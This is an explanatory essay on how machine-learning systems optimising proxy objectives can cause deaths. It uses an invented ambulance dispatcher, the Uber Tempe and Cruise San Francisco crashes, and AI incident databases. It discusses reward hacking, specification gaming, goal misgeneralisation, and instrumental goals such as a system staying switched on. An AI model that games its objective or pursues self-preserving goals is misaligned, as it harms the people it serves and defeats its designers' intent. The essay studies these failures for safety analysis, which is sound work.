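# How machine-learning systems with narrow objectives can cause deaths, and how such failures are found and classified

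## How a system can kill by doing what it was trained to do

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm adjusts a program in many small steps to improve a number that measures success. Designers supply that number and data or feedback, rather than writing a rule for each decision. The number is the *objective*, the quantity that people train or tell the system to maximize or minimize. The *intended outcome* is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. An objective has to be measurable and most intended outcomes aren't, so designers usually use a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy objective*, such as the cost of a patient's treatment in place of the patient's medical need.

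Often the stand-in objective is good enough. But sometimes the action that scores best on it also kills somebody, and the system takes that action even though nothing has broken and nobody meant any harm.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described this danger early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He then imagined using the same technique to control a push-button war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. In a milder example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt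 because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. Wiener concluded that people who cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's cases were thought experiments and folk tales, so the article shows that someone could foresee the problem in 1960, but it isn't evidence of how often the problem happens. His warning was about machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in, a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting him. The bottle factory meets this condition only weakly, because the owner could have stopped production on any day but learned six months too late that he should have.

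### Three kinds of training

The emergency medical service in Copenhagen used a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to identify calls to 112 about a cardiac arrest. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, its developers trained it on recordings of real calls, with one network transcribing the speech and a second program predicting from the text whether somebody's heart had stopped. Training a classifier generally means showing it past cases with known answers and adjusting it to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions. That penalty is the objective, and it doesn't include whether the patient lives.

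The Copenhagen classifier could not send an ambulance either. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how it recalculated the probability of an arrest every second and alerted the dispatcher on screen once the probability passed a threshold. Among confirmed arrests that the classifier had flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when the researchers hid it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The *route of harm*, the chain of events by which a system's output reaches a person's body, went through a dispatcher who was free to ignore the alert.

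A *reinforcement learner* acts repeatedly in a real or simulated environment and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it did. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximizes the reward over time. Ambulance dispatch is a natural use. Cities usually send the closest free ambulance, a rule that ignores the next call. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a learned policy that beat this rule on mean response time in numerical experiments. A policy that looks ahead can keep a crew in a district where another call is likely. The gain therefore comes from being free to send an ambulance other than the nearest one, which can make one patient wait longer to reduce the average response time.

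Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, write the same goal as a formula. Slightly simplified, with $\pi$ for the policy, $n$ for the number of emergencies and $v_i$ for the response time to emergency $i$, it is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right]$$

or in words: find the policy with the lowest expected mean response time. Their system did not learn from rewards, however. They worked out what a dispatcher with full knowledge of the coming calls would have done, and trained the policy to imitate those solutions. In a case study on San Francisco's 911 data this cut the mean response time by up to 30% against current practice. The number that the training algorithm pushed down was the distance from the model solutions, and response time came in only through them. An examiner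 who reads "minimises response time" in a system's documentation still has to ask what number the training used.

A *language model* first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In the common form of training on human ratings, developers then ask people to rate or compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use the predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy here is the rule for choosing the next word given the text so far. The objective is a proxy for a proxy, since predicted approval stands in for approval, which stands in for good advice. Such a model can also receive an objective during use, as an instruction. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent (a model that can act on its own, for instance through a web browser) to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from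 an investment of $100,000. A human assistant would take for granted many limits that the instruction doesn't state.

### An invented dispatcher

Suppose that a city's ambulance service trains a dispatcher by reinforcement learning, in a simulator built from past calls and journey times. The system decides which ambulance goes to which life-threatening emergency, and when. Its score is the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within 8 minutes:

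$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{v_i\le 8\}\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{v_i\le 8\}$ equals 1 if the ambulance takes 8 minutes or less and 0 if it takes longer. The intended outcome is that as few callers as possible die or suffer lasting harm.

If no free crew can reach a patient within 8 minutes, the call scores zero whether the ambulance arrives just after the limit or half an hour after it. Sending an ambulance also ties up a crew that might soon reach someone else in time, so the policy with the highest score may leave the patient waiting for as long as other calls keep coming in. If the patient dies, the software has still worked as trained, and its score may well be higher than if it had sent an ambulance. Under Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's objective, by contrast, every further minute of waiting would have made the score worse.

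The technology in the example is close to current research. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that learns travel times from dispatch records and sends a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest only when the time it is likely to save justifies having one fewer ambulance for other calls. The system's developers worked with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department and tested it on historical records and in simulation.

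The 8-minute target is also modelled on a real one, which every UK country once used for the most urgent calls. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* gives three reasons why it looked like a good measure. People would expect an ambulance service to aim for fast arrival at life-threatening emergencies, services ought to collect the data anyway, and the official rationale was that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 with heart attacks each year. But the target was applied to more kinds of emergency than the science behind it covered. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* traces the measure to a 1979 article by the physician Mickey Eisenberg, who linked short response times to survival after resuscitation and warned in the same article that response time does not show when resuscitation began. Outside cardiac arrest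 and trauma, there is still little evidence that the fastest possible response improves outcomes, according to the review *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*.

England dropped the target after officials concluded that services were meeting it in ways that did not help patients. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) reports that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment, over a million people a year, had a "hidden wait" after the clock stopped because the vehicle that reached them in time, such as a bike, could not take them to hospital. In a formal letter (2017), NHS England promised to end a culture of "hitting the target but missing the point". The current standard for the most urgent calls is an average response time of 7 minutes, with 90% of responses within 15 minutes (Nuffield Trust, *Ambulance response times*).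 Human managers and dispatchers produced the hidden waits without any learning algorithm, so the episode shows a weakness in the measure but not how much further a trained system would exploit it.

### Four stages, and the errors between them

The path from intention to death has four stages: what people wanted, what the designers wrote down as the objective, what the system learned, and what it did. An error can enter between each stage and the next.

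The dispatcher fails at the first step, because people wanted survival and the designers wrote down a share of calls. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses two older terms for the sides of this gap, the ideal specification (what the designer intended) and the design specification (what the designer implemented). For a reinforcement learner, it counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the formula. This is useful because a designer can write a faultless formula and then train on it in a simulator with no traffic jams. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with software written by AI agents, distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people intend and the stated requirements, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. Every simulator leaves things out, and an omission matters when it determines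 whether the program does what people wanted. Leaving the weather out of a dispatcher's simulator doesn't matter on most days, but it probably does when ice closes the ring road.

A flaw in the written objective typically does damage in one of two ways. The system may cause a *side effect*, which is a change to something the objective does not mention. Or it may engage in *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

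The second step, from the written objective to the learned policy, can fail even when the objective is right. Training selects only for behaviour that scored well in the situations it contained. If short journeys and central districts always went together in the simulator, a policy that favours one would earn the same reward as a policy that favours the other, and the designers could not tell from the score which policy they had. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in the training situations but differs from it in new ones. The difference stays hidden until the third step, from policy to action, when the system meets something the training lacked, such as a new ambulance station on the outskirts. Such a mismatch between training and use is called *distribution shift*. It can also cause errors in a system that learned the right goal, by making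 its estimates of journey times wrong.

The stage matters because the repair depends on it. A better formula does nothing for a dispatcher that trained on empty roads.

### Accidents, malfunctions, misuse and errors of prediction

Such failures are usually called *accidents*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents in its abstract as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of real-world AI systems. It later describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. Both definitions cover more than flawed objectives. The paper's introduction also lists carelessness about the learning process and implementation errors, and the paper sorts accidents into five research problems. The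 word "unexpected" fits some cases badly. If the ambulance service's analysts had foreseen that distant patients would wait, and had accepted it, the deaths would result from the analysts' decision, which the software carried out.

According to the same paper, the narrower failure occurs when the objective is wrong, meaning that maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". An examiner can test for this by asking whether the patient would still die if the system were perfectly trained. With the invented dispatcher, the patient would still die, and better training may make things worse.

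A malfunction can deprive people of a system's help whatever its objective is. During the Copenhagen trial, the service received 226,130 calls, but because of downtime the classifier processed only 74.7% of them and could not help the other callers. In misuse, somebody wants the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.

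Ordinary prediction error is harder to distinguish from this kind of failure. The calls processed in Copenhagen included 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, of which the classifier recognized 85.0% and the human dispatchers 77.5%. Some of the patients whose arrests the classifier missed may have died because help came too late. But each miss was a mistake by the classifier's own measure, whereas the dispatch system that abandons a distant patient has made no mistake by its own.

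Even so, errors of prediction can be hard to tell from faulty objectives when someone must set an alert threshold. Blomberg and colleagues found that only 17.8% of the classifier's alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest. A lower threshold would catch more arrests but raise more false alarms, so whoever sets it decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed arrest. If they choose badly, some misses that look like errors of prediction result from a faulty statement of what people wanted. The test also covers only the written objective, so a system with a sound objective but a misgeneralised goal will pass it and can still kill.

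### The examiner's questions

Someone who has to find such a failure before release, or explain a death afterwards, can work through a series of questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the objective caused the harm, or whether the person would have died anyway because of a broken part, a malicious user or an ordinary error. An examiner who wrongly blames the objective will repair something that had nothing to do with the death. If the objective was the cause, the next questions are where the written objective differs from the intended outcome, and whether the gap widens under more *optimisation pressure*, that is, when the system searches more thoroughly for actions that score well. The examiner can then ask what the objective leaves out that the system could damage, and which unplanned strategies would score well. After that come the questions of which goal the system learned, and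 whether it pursues *instrumental goals*, such as staying switched on, because they help with another goal. It makes sense to classify the failure, and to ask how many people it could kill, only after answering these questions.

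## Recorded deaths, and how to tell whether the objective caused them

Several public databases list deaths and injuries linked to AI, but they are of limited use for identifying deaths caused by a system's objective. An entry can show that a system had some part in a death without explaining why the system did what it did.

### What the incident databases contain

In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen looked for fatal and near-fatal incidents in three databases in spring 2025. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and held about 1,000 incidents at the time. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also covers algorithms that aren't AI. The OECD's monitor uses AI to pick incidents out of news articles. Tuovinen searched the first two for "death" and related words such as "kill" and "suicide", and added incidents that the OECD's monitor had classified as deaths. Tuovinen then sorted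 the results into themes, with no second coder to check the sorting.

Tuovinen grouped the incidents into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. Robots were the largest category, with over 50 incidents, but a substantial portion of those robots had no AI in control, because industrial robots typically run conventional programs and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 of the incidents were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. The vast majority of these involved Teslas, and in many cases it is unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, was on. About 15 incidents involved robotic weapons or other military uses of AI. Tuovinen gives no totals for the other categories, calls the study tentative and does not claim that the search was exhaustive. These figures count incidents,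 some of which killed nobody.

Bigger databases don't show how many deaths a system's objective caused. The OECD's monitor tracks over 14,000 entries, according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, but they cover every level of severity. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also includes any harm that follows directly or indirectly from a system's development, use or malfunction, so a crash caused by a broken sensor counts the same as one caused by a bad objective. Staff of the MIT AI Risk Repository use a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database, and they say it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But people submit those reports voluntarily, so deaths that nobody reported are missing however well the reports are classified.

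The AI Incident Database also depends on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) acknowledges the criticism that this limits what the database can teach about implementation failures. It probably also skews which deaths are recorded. If a robotaxi runs somebody over, journalists report it the same night. If the hypothetical dispatcher leaves a man with chest pain waiting for 40 minutes, the service's records show a late ambulance, and no reporter has a reason to suspect the software.

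Calculating a death rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents) told the US Senate that 36,560 people died in crashes on US highways in 2018, and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. People drove almost all of the miles, so comparing this total with the thirty-odd fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles doesn't show which kind of driving is safer. The NTSB also testified that automated driving and collision avoidance could reduce deaths significantly. Testing whether they reduce deaths per mile requires comparing death rates with and without them on similar roads at similar hours, which can't be done from a list of incidents.

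Exposure figures are easy to misuse, too. Before one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company's fleet had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. That makes one death in roughly 560,000 miles, an alarming rate but a misleadingly high one, because nobody would have picked out that route if the crash had happened somewhere else. The robotaxi company Cruise counted over five million miles of driving before the first injury to a pedestrian. This is mildly reassuring about injuries, but deaths are rarer, so estimating their rate takes far more driving.

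### The routes from a system to a person's body

Tuovinen's categories are more useful as routes of harm than as totals, because they help an examiner see what could have interrupted the harm.

With robots, the machine itself strikes the person, and the danger is how quickly this happens. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact, and a human who looked away for most of that time could no longer intervene.

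When AI systems in essential services do harm, it is mostly by withholding help or sending it elsewhere. Tuovinen's examples include a ranking system for liver transplants, a staffing algorithm in a care home, a suicide prevention system for US veterans and a Spanish system for predicting domestic violence, though the part that AI played isn't clear in all of them. The invented dispatcher and medical risk scores also belong in this group. These systems often work slowly enough for a person to overrule them. They are lethal because the people who depend on them are already in danger and may have no other source of help. A dispatcher's supervisor has several minutes to send an ambulance to a patient the software has passed over, but can use that time only if something on the screen draws attention to the patient.

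Hazardous guidance causes harm when a user follows it. People have died after following directions from navigation apps. Most reports about advice from generative AI describe a danger rather than an injury. One exception, based on anecdotal evidence, is a family who were hospitalized after using an AI-generated guide to wild mushrooms. Eating a poisonous mushroom is hard to undo, and the user is the only human check on such guidance. That check is weak because someone who could already tell a poisonous mushroom from an edible one would not need the guide.

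The last two routes, recommended content and chatbots, work by influencing what people do to themselves or others, and the people most at risk are often already vulnerable. Tuovinen warns that a handful of incidents can't establish that social media algorithms caused the deaths. That question belongs to the discussion of systems rewarded for attention or approval.

Outsiders can say least about military target selection. Several of the military incidents in Tuovinen's survey involved remotely controlled machines with no AI, and a human operator decided to attack in almost all of the incidents. Two possible exceptions are the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, allegedly the first fully autonomous weapons to attack people, and the KUB-BLA drones that Russia has used in Ukraine. The Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets has caused controversy, but Tuovinen finds it difficult to say how much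 of the controversy is about the software and how much is about the high rate of Palestinian civilian casualties in Gaza. To judge the software's part in a particular death, an examiner would need to know what it scored, how high a score made someone a target, and how carefully an officer checked the result before the strike. Without this information, the examiner couldn't tell whether the death came from a faulty objective, a threshold that commanders chose knowingly, or a decision they would have made without any software.

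### Three questions about cause

An examiner who can read a system's logs and design documents can ask three questions about a death:

1. Did the action score well by the system's own objective, given what the system had perceived?
2. Would a system with perfect perception and the same objective have done the same thing?
3. Would a corrected objective have prevented the death, even with the perception that the system actually had?

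The first question screens out malfunctions, such as a jammed brake, where the result is bad even by the car's own objective. Each of the other two questions changes only one thing. Let $D(o,p)$ be 1 if the person dies when the system has objective $o$ and perception $p$, and 0 if the person lives. Perception here covers the system's whole estimate of what is around it and what will happen next. Write $o^*$ for a corrected objective and $p^*$ for perfect perception. In any actual death, $D(o,p)=1$. The answer to the second question is the value of $D(o,p^*)$, and the answer to the third is the value of $D(o^*,p)$.

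If $D(o,p^*)=1$ and $D(o^*,p)=0$, the objective explains the death. If the values are reversed, perception explains it. If both are 0, either repair would have been enough to prevent the death, so both faults contributed and naming only one would be misleading. If both are 1, neither repair would have worked alone, and the examiner has to test them together or look for another cause.

In the invented dispatcher example, the objective explains the death. Even with perfect knowledge of traffic and future calls, the system would have left the distant patient waiting, but it would probably have sent the ambulance if its objective had included a penalty for every further minute of waiting.

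The examiner needs a rule for choosing $o^*$, however, because any death looks like the fault of the objective if the correction can be "do not kill this person". The corrected objective has to be one the designers could have written beforehand for every situation the system would meet, and the examiner has to consider its drawbacks in those other situations. The three questions also do not cover the people around the system. An attentive driver or a better manager can prevent a death that bad perception or a bad objective would otherwise cause, so the examiner has to ask about these people separately.

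### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

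| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | no prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between static and travelling along the next lane |
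| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency begins, software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | suppression ends; alarm sounds, car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | operator turns the steering wheel |

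The sensors detected the woman early, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It then used default predictions that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

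Uber's engineers had also written special rules for emergencies, defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for a second so that it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. No alarm sounded when the delay began. If a collision was still coming after that second but the car could avoid it within those limits, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. If it could not avoid the collision, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

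The delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the cars swerve or brake violently. Needless hard braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while Uber's cars were driving themselves, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though such collisions can have many causes.

The answer to the first question is yes, because Uber's car followed its engineers' rules. Those rules have to serve as the objective, since the car had no single score that the NTSB could look up. The car reported no sensor or system failures. For more than four seconds, driving on was correct under those rules because the software had not predicted that anything would be in the way.

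The answer to the second question is fairly clearly no. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman was 243 feet (74 metres) ahead and had just entered the next lane. Stopping in that distance from 44.8 mph requires steady braking at about 2.7 m/s², so a system that knew where she was going could have braked normally without reaching the emergency rules. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing between crosswalks. In the simulation, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her. This was the company's own test, and the newer software had other improvements, but the result is consistent with the braking calculation.

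The third question is harder. Suppose that the software still recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, but a better rule had told it to brake immediately to reduce the force of the crash. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman at that point. Braking instantly at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about

$$\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 22.3}\approx 7.8\ \text{m/s},$$

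or 17 mph instead of 39. But braking could not build up instantly, because of the limit of 5 m/s³. With that limit in place, the car would still have been going at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the figure down to about 23 mph. (These are rough numbers, which ignore any lag in the brakes.) So removing the one-second delay and allowing the car to brake for a softer impact would have achieved little unless the engineers also gave up some smoothness. A full correction might have saved the woman's life, but it would probably not have prevented the collision.

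This death therefore resulted mostly from a failure of perception. The car did so little in the last second because of its emergency rules, which made sense only if a human was watching. NTSB investigators found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start braking in time.

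Uber had made such inattention more likely. A few months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at them. Research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at watching a machine for failures, especially when failures are rare. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, assuming the sensors worked ideally, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

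The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. This doesn't contradict the answer from the three questions, because either good perception or an attentive operator would have prevented the death, and the NTSB was examining the whole operation rather than the software alone.

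### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her 20 feet and caused severe injuries. She survived, according to Carrier Management (2024).

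Much of the evidence comes from investigators hired by the companies involved. Cruise (2024) filed two such reports with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and judged the car more harshly than the law firm had.

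The first impact and the dragging need to be assessed separately. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. The software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the robotaxi sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later. Better perception and prediction would have prevented this impact.

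The car's behaviour a few seconds earlier also suggests a flawed objective. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning component predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with it. If a planner penalises only the collisions it predicts, nothing in its objective makes it slow down for somebody who will be clear by the time it arrives, and perfect perception would not change that. Slowing down, as the law requires, leaves a margin for unexpected events such as the collision that followed. It isn't certain that Cruise's planner worked like this, since the evidence is the car's behaviour rather than a published objective. A slower approach also may not have kept the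 car far enough from the collision to make a difference.

After the impact, the car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. The term means a stable, stopped state that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. It doesn't require the system to weigh the risks and pick the smallest, and the standard that defines it explicitly excludes safety from its scope. This state is a proxy objective, because a stationary car at the edge of the road is usually safer than one in the middle of traffic, but pulling over is not safer when someone is trapped beneath the car.

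The software had classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact. Pulling over therefore fit the design, and the answer to the first question is yes. Carrier Management lists three errors that led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop: it did not detect where the woman was, it misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and it was wrong about its own position. With an accurate picture of the crash, the same rules would have kept the car where it was, so the answer to the second question is no.

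But the answer to the third question is yes. Even with its faulty picture, the car had recent information that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Koopman argues that in this situation it should have needed at least permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving again. Such a rule would have prevented the dragging without better sensors. Cruise could have written it before the crash, because it only requires assuming that a person who disappears next to a car may be under it. The rule would also have left more robotaxis blocking lanes after minor collisions, and San Francisco had already clashed with Cruise over congestion and obstructed emergency crews. If $D$ stands for the dragging instead of a death, both $D(o,p^*)$ and $D(o^*,p)$ are 0 here, so perception and the objective were both at fault.

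Staffing mattered less than in Tempe because the design gave the staff no chance to intervene. The remote assistants connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear that something was badly wrong, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact only because the woman's body had made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

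Management failures mainly affected what outsiders learned afterwards. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi alone and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting this, and the video they showed journalists ended before the dragging. The communications team, which did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day, but the people giving the briefings relied on a video to show it and did not mention it. Connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing the video properly. A database entry based on coverage from those first two days would have recorded either the wrong cause or the wrong injury, depending on which version it followed.

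## Comparing the written objective with what was wanted

An examiner can look for differences between an objective and the intended outcome by listing what people want from the system, marking the items that the objective measures, and asking what the policy with the highest possible score would do to each unmarked item.

The list depends on whom the examiner asks. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained a program to give insulin to a simulated diabetic. They treated low cost as the true aim and low health risk as the proxy, because a poorer patient may want the cheapest treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Either choice is defensible, but the same dosing policy could meet one aim and fail the other, so the list should include what the patients want as well as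 what the system's buyer wants.

For the invented dispatcher, which earns a point for each call that an ambulance reaches within 8 minutes, the comparison might start like this:

| What people want | Does the score measure it? | What the best-scoring policy would do |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance within 8 minutes | Yes | Reach as many calls in time as it can |
| If that is impossible, an ambulance soon afterwards | No | Leave the patient waiting while other calls can still score |
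| Cover for remote districts | Only for calls it can reach in time | Move ambulances to where calls are frequent |
| A vehicle that can carry the patient to hospital | No | Send a motorbike first, if the fleet has any |

The strategies in the last column are only suspected problems. The score rewards them, but a trained policy may never discover some of them, and others may do little damage. The examiner has to quantify them to find out which ones could kill people.

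### The dispatcher in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the service receives 100 life-threatening calls, 90 from the city and 10 from the countryside. A patient's risk of death is 2% if the ambulance arrives within 8 minutes, 3% if it arrives somewhat later and 10% after a very long wait. The service can spread its ambulances over the whole area or keep them all in the city.

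| | Ambulances spread out | All ambulances in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Reached within 8 minutes | 76 | 81 |
| Reached somewhat late | 24 | 9 (all urban) |
| Reached very late | 0 | 10 (all rural) |
| Score | 76% | 81% |
| Expected deaths | 2.24 | 2.89 |

Keeping the ambulances in the city raises the score by five percentage points and expected deaths by 29%. If $A$ is the number of calls reached in time and $B$ the number reached very late, then

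$$\text{expected deaths}=0.02A+0.10B+0.03(100-A-B)=3-0.01A+0.07B.$$

Each additional patient reached in time prevents 0.01 deaths, and each additional patient who waits very long instead of somewhat long causes 0.07. The score includes $A$ and leaves out $B$. Moving to the city lets the policy reach five more calls in time, which prevents 0.05 deaths, but it also adds ten very long waits, which cause 0.70.

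The 10% risk after a very long wait is a guess, but the city policy causes more deaths than the other policy at any risk above 3.5%. Below 3.5%, the score would have led to the right policy. A real service would struggle to estimate these risks for most kinds of emergency.

Past records might not reveal the problem. If human dispatchers had always spread the ambulances out, $B$ would be zero throughout the records, and a higher score would always have gone with fewer expected deaths. An analyst who checked the score against the records would have found it to be an excellent proxy.

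Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of a proxy on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as that of human drivers. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$ (with later rewards discounted). The proxy is *hackable* if

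$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\text{ that maximizes }J(\pi,\tilde R),$$

or in words, if a policy with the best possible proxy score does worse by the true measure than ordinary behaviour did. The dispatcher's score is hackable when the base policy is to spread the ambulances out. The definition puts no limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ in situations that the base policy never produces, so good agreement with historical data is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximize.

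### Wrong weights, wrong measures and narrow measurement

Pan and colleagues sort faulty objectives into three kinds, which need different repairs.

In *misweighting*, the objective contains the right items but gives them the wrong relative importance. Their example is a traffic system that should reduce both travel time and hard acceleration, which increases carbon emissions, but gives acceleration too little weight. In a lethal version, the ambulance service notices the rural patients and changes its score to $A-wB$, where $w$ is the penalty for a very long wait. The expected-deaths formula gives the correct weight as 7. If the managers choose 0.3, the city policy scores 78 and the spread-out policy still scores 76, so the dispatcher keeps using the city policy, which causes 0.65 extra deaths per 100 calls.

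Any weight above 0.5 would make the dispatcher prefer the better of these two policies. A weight of 1 is therefore good enough here, although it is seven times too small. It would fail if the dispatcher found a third option that reached three more patients in time and left two more waiting very long, because the score would rise by 1 and expected deaths by 0.11. So a wrong weight does harm only if it changes which available policy comes out on top. (Flawed objectives of every kind can turn out to be harmless: in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, only five of nine proxies lowered the true reward.)

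The second kind is an *ontological* error, in which the objective uses the wrong measure for the right concept. A traffic system might use average speed instead of travel time, or a video site might use watch time instead of viewers' well-being. The lethal example is a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients but identifies them by what their treatment costs. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the objective contains no measure of sickness to give more weight.

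In an error of *scope*, the measure is sound but covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. England's old ambulance target covered too short a time because it left out the hidden waits, and a patient who died during one would have counted as a success. The fix is to measure for longer.

The boundaries between these errors depend partly on how the examiner writes the list. Someone could describe the dispatcher's original score as giving very long waits the wrong weight (zero), or as using punctuality as a proxy for survival. The label isn't worth arguing over if both descriptions lead to the same repair.

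### When past treatment distorts the measure

Medical records, an obvious source of training data, describe patients whom somebody has already treated or failed to treat. A measure based on these records can therefore be wrong in a way that more data won't fix.

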